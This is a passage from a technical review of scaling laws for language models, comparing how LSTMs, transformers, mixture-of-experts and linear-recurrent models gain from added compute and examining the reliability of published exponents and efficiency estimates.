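The 95 percent interval on the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, but it covers only scatter around the fitted line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the assumed floor and the choice of data, so they recalculated the total with the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. The total ranges from 485 to 35,860, holding the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value.

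They also tried changing only the exponent, which gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. This range is less informative because the coefficient is the curve's height at 1 FLOP, and changing the slope from that point moves the curve away from the losses the team measured.

A small difference in loss could produce a 25 percent error in the gap between the exponents. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs and the largest transformer run about twice that, so the fits cover little more than one order of magnitude. Over a tenfold range, the whole gap changes the loss by about 0.17 nats, and a quarter of it by about 0.04. If the largest LSTMs were 0.04 nats further from their best achievable loss than the smallest ones, correcting for that would reduce the total from 3,360 to about 485.

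The LSTM may not have been tuned well. Its original recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. This drop is several times the 0.17 nats that matter for the slope. They fixed that problem but kept other inherited settings. For example, the training procedure sends error signals back through at most 32 tokens, so the LSTM gets no direct training in connections longer than that. They found very little literature on scaling LSTMs to guide their choices.

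The LSTMs' small size is a further problem. The largest is 384 units wide and has 20.5 million parameters, of which 19.3 million are in the vocabulary table it uses for both input and output and only 1.2 million are in the recurrent layer. The table grows in proportion to the model's width and the recurrent layer in proportion to the width squared, so the recurrent layer would hold a much larger share of the parameters in a much wider LSTM. A larger LSTM would probably need more layers too. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse losses and a lower exponent, but Droppo and Elibol's speech models worked best with about one layer per 256 units of width. A one-layer curve may therefore be a poor guide to the performance of the best LSTM that could be built with 10^22 FLOPs.

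The transformer's curve is therefore probably steeper than this particular LSTM's, since it would take a fairly large tuning error that grows with scale to remove the difference. The several-hundredfold gain is much less certain. The result also does not carry over to modern recurrent models such as xLSTM, whose best models lie close to the transformer's line of loss against size in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025).

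### What the historical record shows

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results for 231 language models on three standard text collections, rather than training new models for a controlled comparison. They fitted a Chinchilla-style formula in which parameters and data become more effective each year, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency.

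They also tested whether the exponents had changed. The comparison below shows each formula's best mean squared error when predicting models left out of the fit:

| Formula | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gains, the same exponents for all models | 0.049 |
| Yearly efficiency gains, separate exponents for transformers | 0.050 |
| No efficiency gains, exponents that drift over time | 0.063 |
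| No progress of any kind | 0.063 |

Letting the exponents drift was no better than assuming no progress, and Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through changing exponents had been negligible.

This conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues than it first appears. A smooth drift over the years is a poor description of one design replacing another. A formula with separate exponents for transformers is much closer to Gundlach's hypothesis, and it did almost as well as the best one. Compute budgets also rose steadily over the same period, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a gain that grows with compute hard to separate from one that grows with time. The models in their collection also differ in tokenizer, text window and evaluation method, which adds noise that a controlled experiment avoids.

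Their separate estimate of the transformer's contribution has a similar limitation. It puts the gain at 7.2 at 10^25 FLOPs, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The formula multiplies both penalties by the same constant for every transformer, which lowers the curve without changing its exponents. The estimated gain therefore hardly varies with compute (it is 6.6 at 10^22 FLOPs), whatever the true relationship is.

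Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally. They never observed a gain that large in their data, and they note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whose total is 6.5 times lower, suggest that the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, small improvements they did not test, or errors in their exponents. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also lists better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes as possible sources of much of the measured progress.

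### Progress depends on the baseline

If exponents differ, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture researchers choose as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm and differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. They assume that these models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so the series shows no algorithmic progress relative to dense transformers after the initial doubling.

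Measured against LSTMs, the same series improves by about 63 percent a year. The gain over an LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of the transformer's compute, and the cube root of 4.1, the yearly growth factor in compute, is 1.6. The gain rises even without new inventions, because the two architectures' scaling curves diverge as compute increases.

A forecaster who treats the 63 percent as a rate of invention and adds it to expected growth in compute would count the same improvement twice, because the transformer's scaling law already includes it. If budgets stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too, even if researchers kept working at the same pace. Forethought regards scale-dependent algorithms as weak evidence against using past progress to predict how much more will come.

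### Three earlier answers

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) reported that architecture does not change the data exponent. The team trained word-prediction models on portions of a billion-word dataset, from 0.1 to 40 percent, and looked for the best model size for each portion. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, whose internal structure is quite different, all had an exponent of 0.0656, to within 1 percent. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 percent less accurate throughout. Two kinds of speech recogniser also shared an exponent, of about 0.299.

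Hestness and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to search for architectures on small datasets, because the best design would keep its relative advantage on larger ones. But all of their language models were recurrent, and they did not test a transformer.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to that test with translation models of about 300 million parameters. They compared a standard transformer, a transformer that reads the source sentence and passes it to an LSTM that writes the translation, and a transformer without a separate reading part. For training sets of up to 512 million sentence pairs, they fitted

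L(D) = a·(1/D + c)^p

where c reflects the model's limited capacity. One exponent p of about 1/4 fitted all three designs, with different values of a and c. When data is the bottleneck, a design with a 5 percent higher coefficient then needs 1.05^4, or about 1.2, times as much data at every scale. Bansal and colleagues caution that this might not hold for very different architectures, and even their LSTM design relied on a transformer for half of its work.

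Droppo and Elibol reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict upcoming sound. The compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with the same floor for both. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the trends implied that transformers would eventually overtake them. With these exponents, the transformer's gain grows as C^0.15, about half as fast on a logarithmic scale as in Gundlach and colleagues' text experiments. The absolute values may be unreliable, because fully trained transformers in the same study had exponents below 0.02 for both size and data, and under the Chinchilla formula the compute exponent should be lower than either.

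The disagreement may come partly from what each team varied. Hestness and Bansal measured how loss falls with data, while Droppo and Gundlach measured how it falls with compute. If two architectures share the data exponent β but differ in the size exponent α, their data curves can be parallel while their compute frontiers, which have exponent αβ/(α+β), are not. Hestness and colleagues' results suggest such a difference. The best size for their four-layer LSTMs grew as D^0.78, and for the two-layer ones as D^0.69, which they took as a sign that the deeper models used extra parameters less effectively.

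### Ten architectures at once

In the first broad comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained more than 100 models with ten kinds of architecture, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The architectures included mixture-of-experts models, designs with attention that needs less compute, and others that replace some or all attention with convolutions, which combine nearby tokens. They trained every model for 524,288 steps on C4, then trained it further on language-understanding tasks.

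For each architecture, the team fitted a straight line to loss against compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, although it did not have the lowest loss at every level of compute. The slope was 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed; 0.25 for Performer, whose attention compute grows only in proportion to text length; and 0.08 for ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer.

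The transformer's slope of 0.54 matches the drop in loss, in nats, for each tenfold increase in the compute of a single prediction, so these slopes are not scaling exponents. The calculation also doesn't subtract a loss floor. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the ratio of data to model size varied widely and the runs do not trace a compute-optimal frontier. The published slopes also seem to include runs that are missing from the paper's main results, since the Performer models listed there give about 0.49 by the same calculation.

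One badly chosen model can also change a slope considerably. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, has a published slope of 0.23. Its largest version had a higher loss than the version before it, 1.62 nats against 1.56, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled that largest version poorly. The four smaller Switch models in the main results give a slope of about 0.50, close to the transformer's.

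The changes in ranking are more useful than the slopes. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the second-smallest Evolved Transformer scored 66.2 and the matching standard transformer 65.3. At the largest size, the standard transformer led 81.5 to 78.3. The Evolved Transformer's lead at the smaller size was slight and took about 14 percent more compute, but a test at that size alone would have favoured the design that did worse at the largest size.

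Tay and colleagues also found large differences in task performance between models with almost the same pretraining loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer, large | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer, largest | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel Transformer, largest | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
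| MLP-Mixer, largest | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

GLUE is another set of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers that process the input. MLP-Mixer replaces attention in those layers with a fixed mixing of tokens. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE often requires a model to compare one part of the input with another, and that designs without attention in those layers are poorly suited to this. Under a scaling law for pretraining loss, the MLP-Mixer and the large transformer would have looked equal, even though their SuperGLUE scores differed by 19 points.

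## Mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have published more scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models than for any other alternative to the dense transformer. These models usually reach a lower loss than a dense transformer trained with the same compute. Forecasters need to know how this advantage changes as compute increases, but researchers have variously concluded that it shrinks, stays constant or grows.

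### Routing and the several meanings of N

The router in each expert layer scores every expert using the token's vector, and the layer adds up the outputs of the few highest-scoring experts. Developers usually add a training penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. Each expert therefore learns from only a fraction of the tokens in a batch.

The activation ratio is the share of experts that a token uses. Ling-mini-beta, a test model from Ant Group, has 384 selectable experts in each expert layer plus one shared expert that processes every token. Each token uses 12 of the 384 plus the shared expert, so the ratio is 13/385, or 3.4 percent. Choosing one expert from 32 gives almost the same ratio but allows only 32 combinations, while choosing 12 from 384 allows more than 10^22.

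Granularity describes how finely a developer has divided the experts. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, define it as the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. The Ling team's paper, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition that gives half that value for the same expert.

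In the dense scaling law, the parameter count N determines both the size penalty, A/N^α, and the compute needed per token, which limits how many tokens a model can be trained on with a given compute budget. In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameters largely determine the compute per token, but the total parameters also affect the loss. Ling-mini-beta has 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total, and its loss came close to that of a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model, so using either of its counts as N in the dense formula would give the wrong loss.

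Compute per token is also distinct from parameter count, because comparing tokens in attention takes computation but no parameters. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists three designs that use nearly the same compute per token but have between 5.28 and 10.02 billion total parameters. Published scaling laws also use N for different counts.

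### The prediction that experts would stop helping

The first major law came from DeepMind. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including dense baselines, with up to 512 experts per layer. They began with a formula in which size and expert count lower the loss independently. It missed some losses by more than 0.2 nats, because experts helped large models less than small ones. They therefore added an interaction between the two:

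log L = a·log N + b·log X + c·log N·log X + d

N is the number of active parameters, and X is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect tapers off at both extremes. For the best of the three routing methods, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009, with logarithms to base 10. The slope b + c·log N measures the effect of adding experts. It is −0.036 for a model with 100 million active parameters and −0.027 for one with a billion, and it reaches zero when log N = −b/c, at about a trillion active parameters.

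With unrounded coefficients, the law predicts that the benefit over a dense model disappears at 937 billion active parameters. The threshold is 85 billion for a router trained by reinforcement learning and 83 billion for a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's ID number. Above these sizes, the law predicts that a dense model would do at least as well.

Every model in the study trained on 130 billion tokens. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on this number and expected them to rise with longer training. The formula also omits the floor below which loss cannot fall. A larger model's loss is closer to this floor, so an improvement that always saves the same proportion of compute changes log L less as models grow. When the amount of data is fixed, the penalty from limited data does not shrink with model size, so it effectively raises the floor. The interaction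 term would therefore reflect some decline in the improvement even if the proportion of compute saved were constant.

### Why longer training reversed the prediction

Krajewski and colleagues varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens and the granularity from 1 to 16, in more than 100 runs. Their law is the Chinchilla formula with a size coefficient that depends on granularity G:

L = E + (a + h/G^s)/N^α + b/D^β

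N is now the total parameter count, and the expert layers always hold 64 times the parameters of an ordinary feed-forward part. The fit gave h = 2.1 and s = 0.58, so finer experts help with diminishing returns. The other values, with a separate fit for dense models, were:

| Model | Size coefficient a | Size exponent α | Data coefficient b | Data exponent β | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 | 0.47 |
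| Dense | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 | 0.47 |

Expert models have a lower size exponent and a higher data exponent than dense models. If the model grows while the data stays fixed, only the size penalty shrinks, and it shrinks more slowly for expert models. If the data grows too, the data penalty also shrinks, and it shrinks faster for expert models. Combining the two exponents gives a compute frontier exponent of 0.0645 for expert models and 0.0633 for dense ones, so the gain from experts grows with compute.

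Krajewski and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient than dense models at every compute budget when both get the optimal amount of training. They estimate a 20-fold compute saving for an expert model trained with 10^20 FLOPs, rising above 40-fold at 10^25.

These savings are probably too high. The expert models had only about 3 to 86 million active parameters, so by the 6ND rule none used more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOPs. A 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOPs implies a comparison with a dense model at 2 × 10^21, and the fitted dense curve is unusually shallow, so even a small difference in loss translates into a large difference in compute. The team also used the same training settings across experiments. The 40-fold figure also depends on changing the design with scale, since the best granularity rises from 8 at about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 64 at 6 × 10^24. With granularity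 held constant, the published exponents would raise the gain by only about a quarter over five orders of magnitude of compute.

### Laws that include sparsity

Clark's law has no variable for training data, and Krajewski's fixes the expansion of the expert layers at 64. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied model size, compute and the sparsity S, which is the fraction of experts that a token does not use. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss if total size was free to grow. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more training tokens.

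The slope of loss against sparsity did not differ significantly between compute budgets. This is evidence that the benefit of sparsity does not vanish with scale, and it implies that the compute saving grows as the reducible loss falls. At the Chinchilla frontier exponent of 0.154, a drop of 0.1 nats is equivalent to a 1.8-fold saving in compute when the reducible loss is 1.2 nats, and a 2.4-fold saving when it is 0.8 nats.

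Abnar and colleagues propose the formula

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ·N^η)

where N is total parameters. The term c/(1−S)^λ remains even when N and D are unlimited, so this formula allows sparsity to change the floor. The laws from Krajewski's group assume that it cannot.

A more direct test of the exponents is *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), which fits dense and expert models together. The team trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 1 to 32 experts, of which each token uses one. For any number of experts, their law has the Chinchilla form

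L = E + m/N^μ + n/D^ν

with N as active parameters and a floor of 1.36. The coefficients m and n are powers of the adjusted expert count, and the exponents μ and ν change in proportion to its logarithm.

| Experts | Size exponent μ | Data exponent ν | Frontier exponent | Best active parameters at 10^22 FLOPs | Best training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion |
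| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.098 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.098 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion |

Adding experts lowers the size exponent and raises the data exponent. These changes nearly cancel in the frontier exponent, so the compute gain grows slowly with scale. With 32 experts, it rises from about 2.9 at 10^20 FLOPs to about 3.4 at 10^22. Either exponent taken alone would suggest a much larger change in scaling.

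This law also helps explain Clark's result. If every model trains on 130 billion tokens, 32 experts lower the loss by 0.22 nats at 100 million active parameters, 0.14 at a billion and 0.09 at 10 billion. The benefit then levels off at about 0.06 or 0.07 nats. Clark's formula would instead extend the early decline in a straight line to zero. Under the joint law, a dense model has a lower loss than the 32-expert model only when both are very large and train on very little data, around 2 billion tokens or less.

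The advantage can still disappear when memory is limited, because experts take up memory even when idle. For a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best number of experts falls from 16 at a training budget of 10^21 FLOPs to one (a dense model) at 10^23. Abnar and colleagues likewise found that the best sparsity falls as compute rises if total parameters stay fixed.

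### Efficiency leverage

Instead of the loss, Tian and colleagues modelled the compute-equivalent gain of an expert model over a dense one, which they call efficiency leverage. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and split of compute change with budget, then varied one design choice at a time at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

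A lower activation ratio reduced the loss at every budget, down to 0.8 percent, the lowest ratio tested. The best granularity was around 12, and finer experts increased the loss. Krajewski's law has no optimal granularity, though it covers a coarser range once the two definitions of granularity are matched. The proportion of shared experts and the placement of dense layers mattered much less.

The fitted law raises the activation ratio to a power that depends on compute:

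gain = Â^(a + d·log C + g(G))

Â is the activation ratio A plus about 0.016, an adjustment that makes the benefit taper off at very low ratios. The constants are a = 1.23 and d = −0.0761, and g(G) = 0.0167·(log₂ G)² − 0.117·log₂ G. The logarithm of compute is to base 10, the choice that reproduces the paper's predictions.

The part that contains compute can be rewritten with the identity

Â^(d·log C) = C^(d·log Â)

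which gives

gain = Â^(a + g(G)) · C^(d·log Â)

For a fixed design, only compute, C, varies, so the gain is a power of C. The exponent is positive because d and log Â are both negative. At an activation ratio of 3.1 percent, Â is 0.047 and its logarithm is −1.33, so the gain grows as C^0.10.

An expert model trained with compute C therefore matches a dense model trained with an amount proportional to C^1.10. If the dense loss falls as C^−p, the expert model's falls as C^−1.1p, a frontier exponent 10 percent higher. The law gives these gains at a granularity of 12:

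| Activation ratio | Gain at 10^20 FLOPs | At 10^22 | At 10^24 | Growth with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | C^0.04 |
| 7.8% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | C^0.08 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 12 | C^0.10 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 | 20 | C^0.12 |

The last two budgets are about 30 and 3,000 times larger than any in the fit. Tian and colleagues also fitted loss curves without a floor, but that is unlikely to have created the growth in the gain. The expert model is closer to the floor at any given budget, so omitting the floor should make its curve look too shallow and the gain appear to shrink. A more serious weakness is that they assume the design choices act largely independently, as they acknowledge.

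To check the law, the team trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, and a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens. Their final training losses differed by about 0.01 nats, and their average benchmark scores were 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model. With equal data, compute is roughly proportional to active parameters, so Ling-mini-beta used about one-seventh as much compute as the dense model.

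By the team's formulas, both models trained on three to four times the compute-optimal amount of data, which would have been about 0.23 trillion tokens for the expert model's compute budget and 0.33 trillion for the dense model's. The gain between compute-optimal models could therefore differ from the sevenfold figure.

The result gives some support to the idea that the gain grows with compute, though it comes from a single pair of models. For this design, the law gives a gain of 4.9 at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, the largest budget in the fit, and 6.5 at the 5 × 10^21 FLOPs that Ling-mini-beta used. If the gain had stopped growing at the largest fitted budget, the measured figure would have been near 4.9, but it was about 7.

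### The best split of compute

With M as compute per token, so that C = M·D, Tian and colleagues found these compute-optimal rules on the same data:

| Model | Compute per token M | Training tokens D |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.0655·C^0.5422 | 15.2582·C^0.4578 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.1915·C^0.5095 | 5.2232·C^0.4905 |

At 10^22 FLOPs, the dense rule gives 180 billion training tokens and the expert rule gives 323 billion. A developer who used the dense rule for an expert model would therefore spend 1.8 times too much compute per token and train on 44 percent too few tokens. Tian and colleagues think this kind of undertraining is why Clark's expert models appeared to lose their advantage.

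In the 32-expert version of Ludziejewski's law, a 1.8-fold error in model size wastes only about 7 percent of the compute. But the error from using the dense rule grows with the budget, from 1.3-fold at 10^18 FLOPs to a projected 2.4-fold at 10^26, where it would waste about 18 percent. Reusing that rule would therefore make the expert model's curve look slightly too shallow, and a small-scale test would not show the problem.

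Later studies disagree on how the allocation rule for expert models differs from the dense rule. In Tian's formulas, the best dense model uses 1.5 times as much compute per token as the best expert model at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.8 times as much at 10^22. In Ludziejewski's law, the corresponding ratio of active parameters falls from 2.5 to 1.5 over the same range. Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 expert models and found that the best compute per token grows as C^0.5437, which almost matches Tian's dense exponent. In all three studies, the optimum uses more data than their own dense rule or a similar one would give, but none provides an allocation exponent that a developer could safely reuse.

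### Whether the gain is constant

Forethought disputes the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture-of-experts models. It argues that the true gain is probably larger and depends strongly on scale, citing Tian's sevenfold estimate at 10^22 FLOPs and Krajewski's 20-fold estimate at 10^20.

The evidence that sparse models have a gain above two is stronger than the evidence that this gain grows quickly with compute. Krajewski's, Ludziejewski's and Tian's laws all give a gain of more than two at 10^20 FLOPs. In all three, the gain grows slowly with compute C, as C^0.04 for Ludziejewski's 32-expert models, about C^0.06 for Krajewski's and C^0.10 for Tian's at 3.1 percent activation. At these rates, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.2 to 1.6. For comparison, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew as C^0.28 in Gundlach's experiments.

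Some of the disagreement is about which mixture-of-experts models to count. Mixtral, a well-known earlier design, uses two of its eight experts, an activation ratio of 25 percent. For that ratio at 10^22 FLOPs, Tian's law gives a gain of 2.4 even with the best granularity, so a factor of two is reasonable for similar designs but too low for recent models that activate 3 percent of their experts.

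Replacing the constant 2 with a gain of 3.4 to 7 would raise Gundlach's total of 3,360 to between 5,700 and 12,000. In Gundlach's example of a series of mixture-of-experts models whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the series does not improve further on dense transformers after the initial doubling. If the gain instead grew with compute C, as C^0.04 to C^0.10, the series would appear to improve on dense transformers by 6 to 15 percent a year without any new invention.

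### Exponents or constants

Liu and Gore expect experts to leave the exponents alone, and a 2026 theoretical paper reaches a similar result by a different route. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on the error of an expert model trained on n examples:

error ≲ N^(−2s/d) + N/n + R/n

N is the number of active parameters, s measures how smooth the target function is, and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really varies. If we ignore R and choose the best N for a compute budget C ≈ nN, the error falls as C^(−s/(s+d)), the same rate as for a dense network. Routing enters the theory only through R, which grows with k·log(eX/k) when each token uses k of X experts, so using experts changes the constants but not the exponent.

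The limit is a worst case, so real models may do better, and the paper's own small experiments depart from it. With at most 8 experts for each active one, loss rose with the routing term, as the theory predicts. With larger pools, loss fell as the routing term grew. When each token used 4 experts, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the routing term grew by more than half. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to experts specialising, which the theory does not cover.

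For a fixed design, then, most of the benefit is a change in the constant. The fitted frontier exponents are 2 to 10 percent higher than the dense ones, but tuning and the choice of floor can cause errors as large as the low end of that range. Even a 10 percent increase is hard to confirm with data spanning two or three orders of magnitude of compute.

A forecast for the whole family of models differs from one for a single design, because developers can make their models sparser as budgets grow. Under Tian's law, reducing the activation ratio from 7.8 percent at 10^20 FLOPs to 0.8 percent at 10^24 raises the gain from 3.2 to 20. The gain therefore grows as about C^0.20, faster than for any single design in the table. A curve drawn through successive flagship models would look much steeper than the curve for any one of them, until developers could not reduce the activation ratio further.

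### Predicting one sparsity from another

A scaling law that includes sparsity as a variable can predict the performance of nearby designs well. Ludziejewski's joint formula had a typical error of 0.0039 nats on 30 held-out runs, compared with 0.0041 for Chinchilla fits made separately for each number of experts. Tian and colleagues fitted their law only to gains below 6, and it predicted the larger gains they had set aside.

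Training settings also transfer over a limited range. Tian's rules for learning rate and batch size were fitted to models with 7.8 percent activation and stayed close to optimal from 4.7 to 10.9 percent. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a learning-rate rule to models with 1 and 8 experts, and it also worked for models with 4 and 32. The rule lowers the learning rate as the number of experts grows, by a factor of about 2.4 from 1 to 32. A version that ignored the number of experts made clearly wrong predictions at 32.

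A fit at a single sparsity cannot show how the coefficients and exponents change with sparsity. Even fits at several sparsities can mislead if they all lie on one side of a change in behaviour. For example, a reader who saw only the results for small expert pools in Zoubeirou a Mayaki's experiments would have concluded that adding experts does harm.

The laws also do not show where the benefit of sparsity ends. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At every budget, the predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest designs in their data, with about 98.5 percent of parameters inactive. A developer who relied on the formula alone would therefore always choose the sparsest design available.

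Sarkar and colleagues found that hardware limits the benefit of sparsity. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so a cluster completes less useful computation in the same number of days. For four servers running for five days, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one. In larger training runs, with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs reversed when they measured hardware time instead of theoretical FLOPs, as their model had predicted. A compute gain measured in FLOPs can therefore overstate what a sparser model would save on a real cluster.

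## Linear-recurrent and hybrid models

Linear-recurrent and hybrid models change how the model uses earlier text when it processes each token. This affects both compute and loss, so comparisons with the transformer depend on the length of the training texts. Large studies of xLSTM and Olmo Hybrid both found lower loss than the transformer's for the same compute, but no clear difference in exponent. The Olmo Hybrid study still projects savings that grow with model size.

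### Replacing attention with a fixed-size state

In an attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current query with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values, so it has to store every key and value. A linear-recurrent layer adds them all into one table, S. In Lightning Attention, one of the simplest versions, the update and output for token t are

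S_t = γ·S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ and output = S_t·q_t

The product v_t·k_tᵀ files the value v_t under its key k_t, and multiplying the table by a query q_t retrieves the values filed under similar keys. The constant γ is below 1 and makes old entries fade. Mamba-2 recalculates γ for each token. Gated DeltaNet's fading, erasing and writing combine into one update:

S_t = g_t·S_(t−1)·(I − w_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + w_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

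Here g_t controls the fading, and w_t controls the erasing and writing.

Recall is the weak point of models with a fixed-size state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) found that recall in simplified Mamba models depends on the total state size across all layers. One layer with a state size of 12 recalled as accurately as four layers with a state size of 3 each. Merrill and colleagues tested small four-layer models on looking up one bit in a list, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Every design was perfect with 32 bits. With 128 bits, pure Gated DeltaNet was right 68 percent of the time, the transformer 96 percent and the hybrid 100 percent.

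The compute saving from a fixed-size state also depends on text length. According to the formulas in the Olmo Hybrid study, an attention layer of width d needs 4d² + ds multiply-adds per token for texts of s tokens, excluding the feed-forward part. The first term is for computing the queries, keys, values and output, and the second is for comparing each token with the earlier ones. A Gated DeltaNet layer has no term in s, but its wider values and extra gate raise the first term to about 6d² with Olmo Hybrid's proportions. Updating the state adds about 7 million multiply-adds per token at a width of 4,096. At that width, the recurrent layer needs as much compute as the full-attention layer it replaces when texts are about 10,000 tokens long, and more when they are shorter.

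Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a similar figure in *Every Attention Matters*, the Ling team's report on its Ring-linear models. They observe that linear attention's advantage becomes pronounced only beyond about 8,000 tokens, while most pretraining uses texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

### The xLSTM study

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) published the first widely cited scaling curves for a modern recurrent model. They followed the Chinchilla protocol and reported the first attention-free model to match a strong transformer recipe, which they called Transformer++. This recipe included several improvements over the GPT-3 design. Without these improvements in the baseline, the comparison would have overstated the benefit of recurrence, because transformers can make the same gains. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) repeated the comparison for Mamba-2, with models of about 125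 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* covers a much wider range, with 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The standard context window was 8,192 tokens, and the team counted the compute of every operation, including attention. xLSTM had lower loss than the transformers across almost five orders of magnitude of compute.

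One set of runs held the number of tokens per parameter fixed while the models grew. For each ratio, the team fitted loss as a power of compute, without subtracting a floor:

| Fitted exponent | 22 tokens per parameter | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The transformer's exponent is slightly higher every time. Taken literally, the values at 22 tokens per parameter imply that xLSTM's compute gain would nearly halve over four orders of magnitude. But two effects could produce a gap of this size even if the underlying exponents were equal.

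The first is the missing floor. Suppose the floor is 1.6 nats, the transformer's reducible loss is 1 nat, and xLSTM's is 5 percent lower. As with the mixture-of-experts fits, leaving out the floor makes the better model's exponent look smaller, here by about 3 percent (0.048 instead of 0.050).

The second is the compute that attention requires. By the n/(12d) rule, a window of 8,192 tokens adds 67 percent to a transformer's compute at a width of 1,024, but 17 percent at a width of 4,096. A design that avoids this extra compute therefore saves a smaller share of the total as models get wider. If width and depth grow together at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, this shrinking share alone would make the transformer's exponent look about 4 percent higher.

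The team also fitted the whole loss surface with the coupled formula, which again described the runs better than the additive version. For xLSTM, the formula's extra exponent k was about a quarter. The frontier exponent is between 0.082 and 0.088, and the floor is between 1.07 and 1.20 nats, depending on how strongly the fit discounts outliers. Differences between architectures would have to be larger than these spreads to mean much.

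The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute to combine tokens, which leaves more for a larger model. In constant-compute sweeps at five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, the best xLSTM at each budget had more parameters than the best transformer and trained on a similar number of tokens. The best models of both kinds lie close to a single line of loss against size, so xLSTMs do not appear to reach much lower loss than transformers of the same size.

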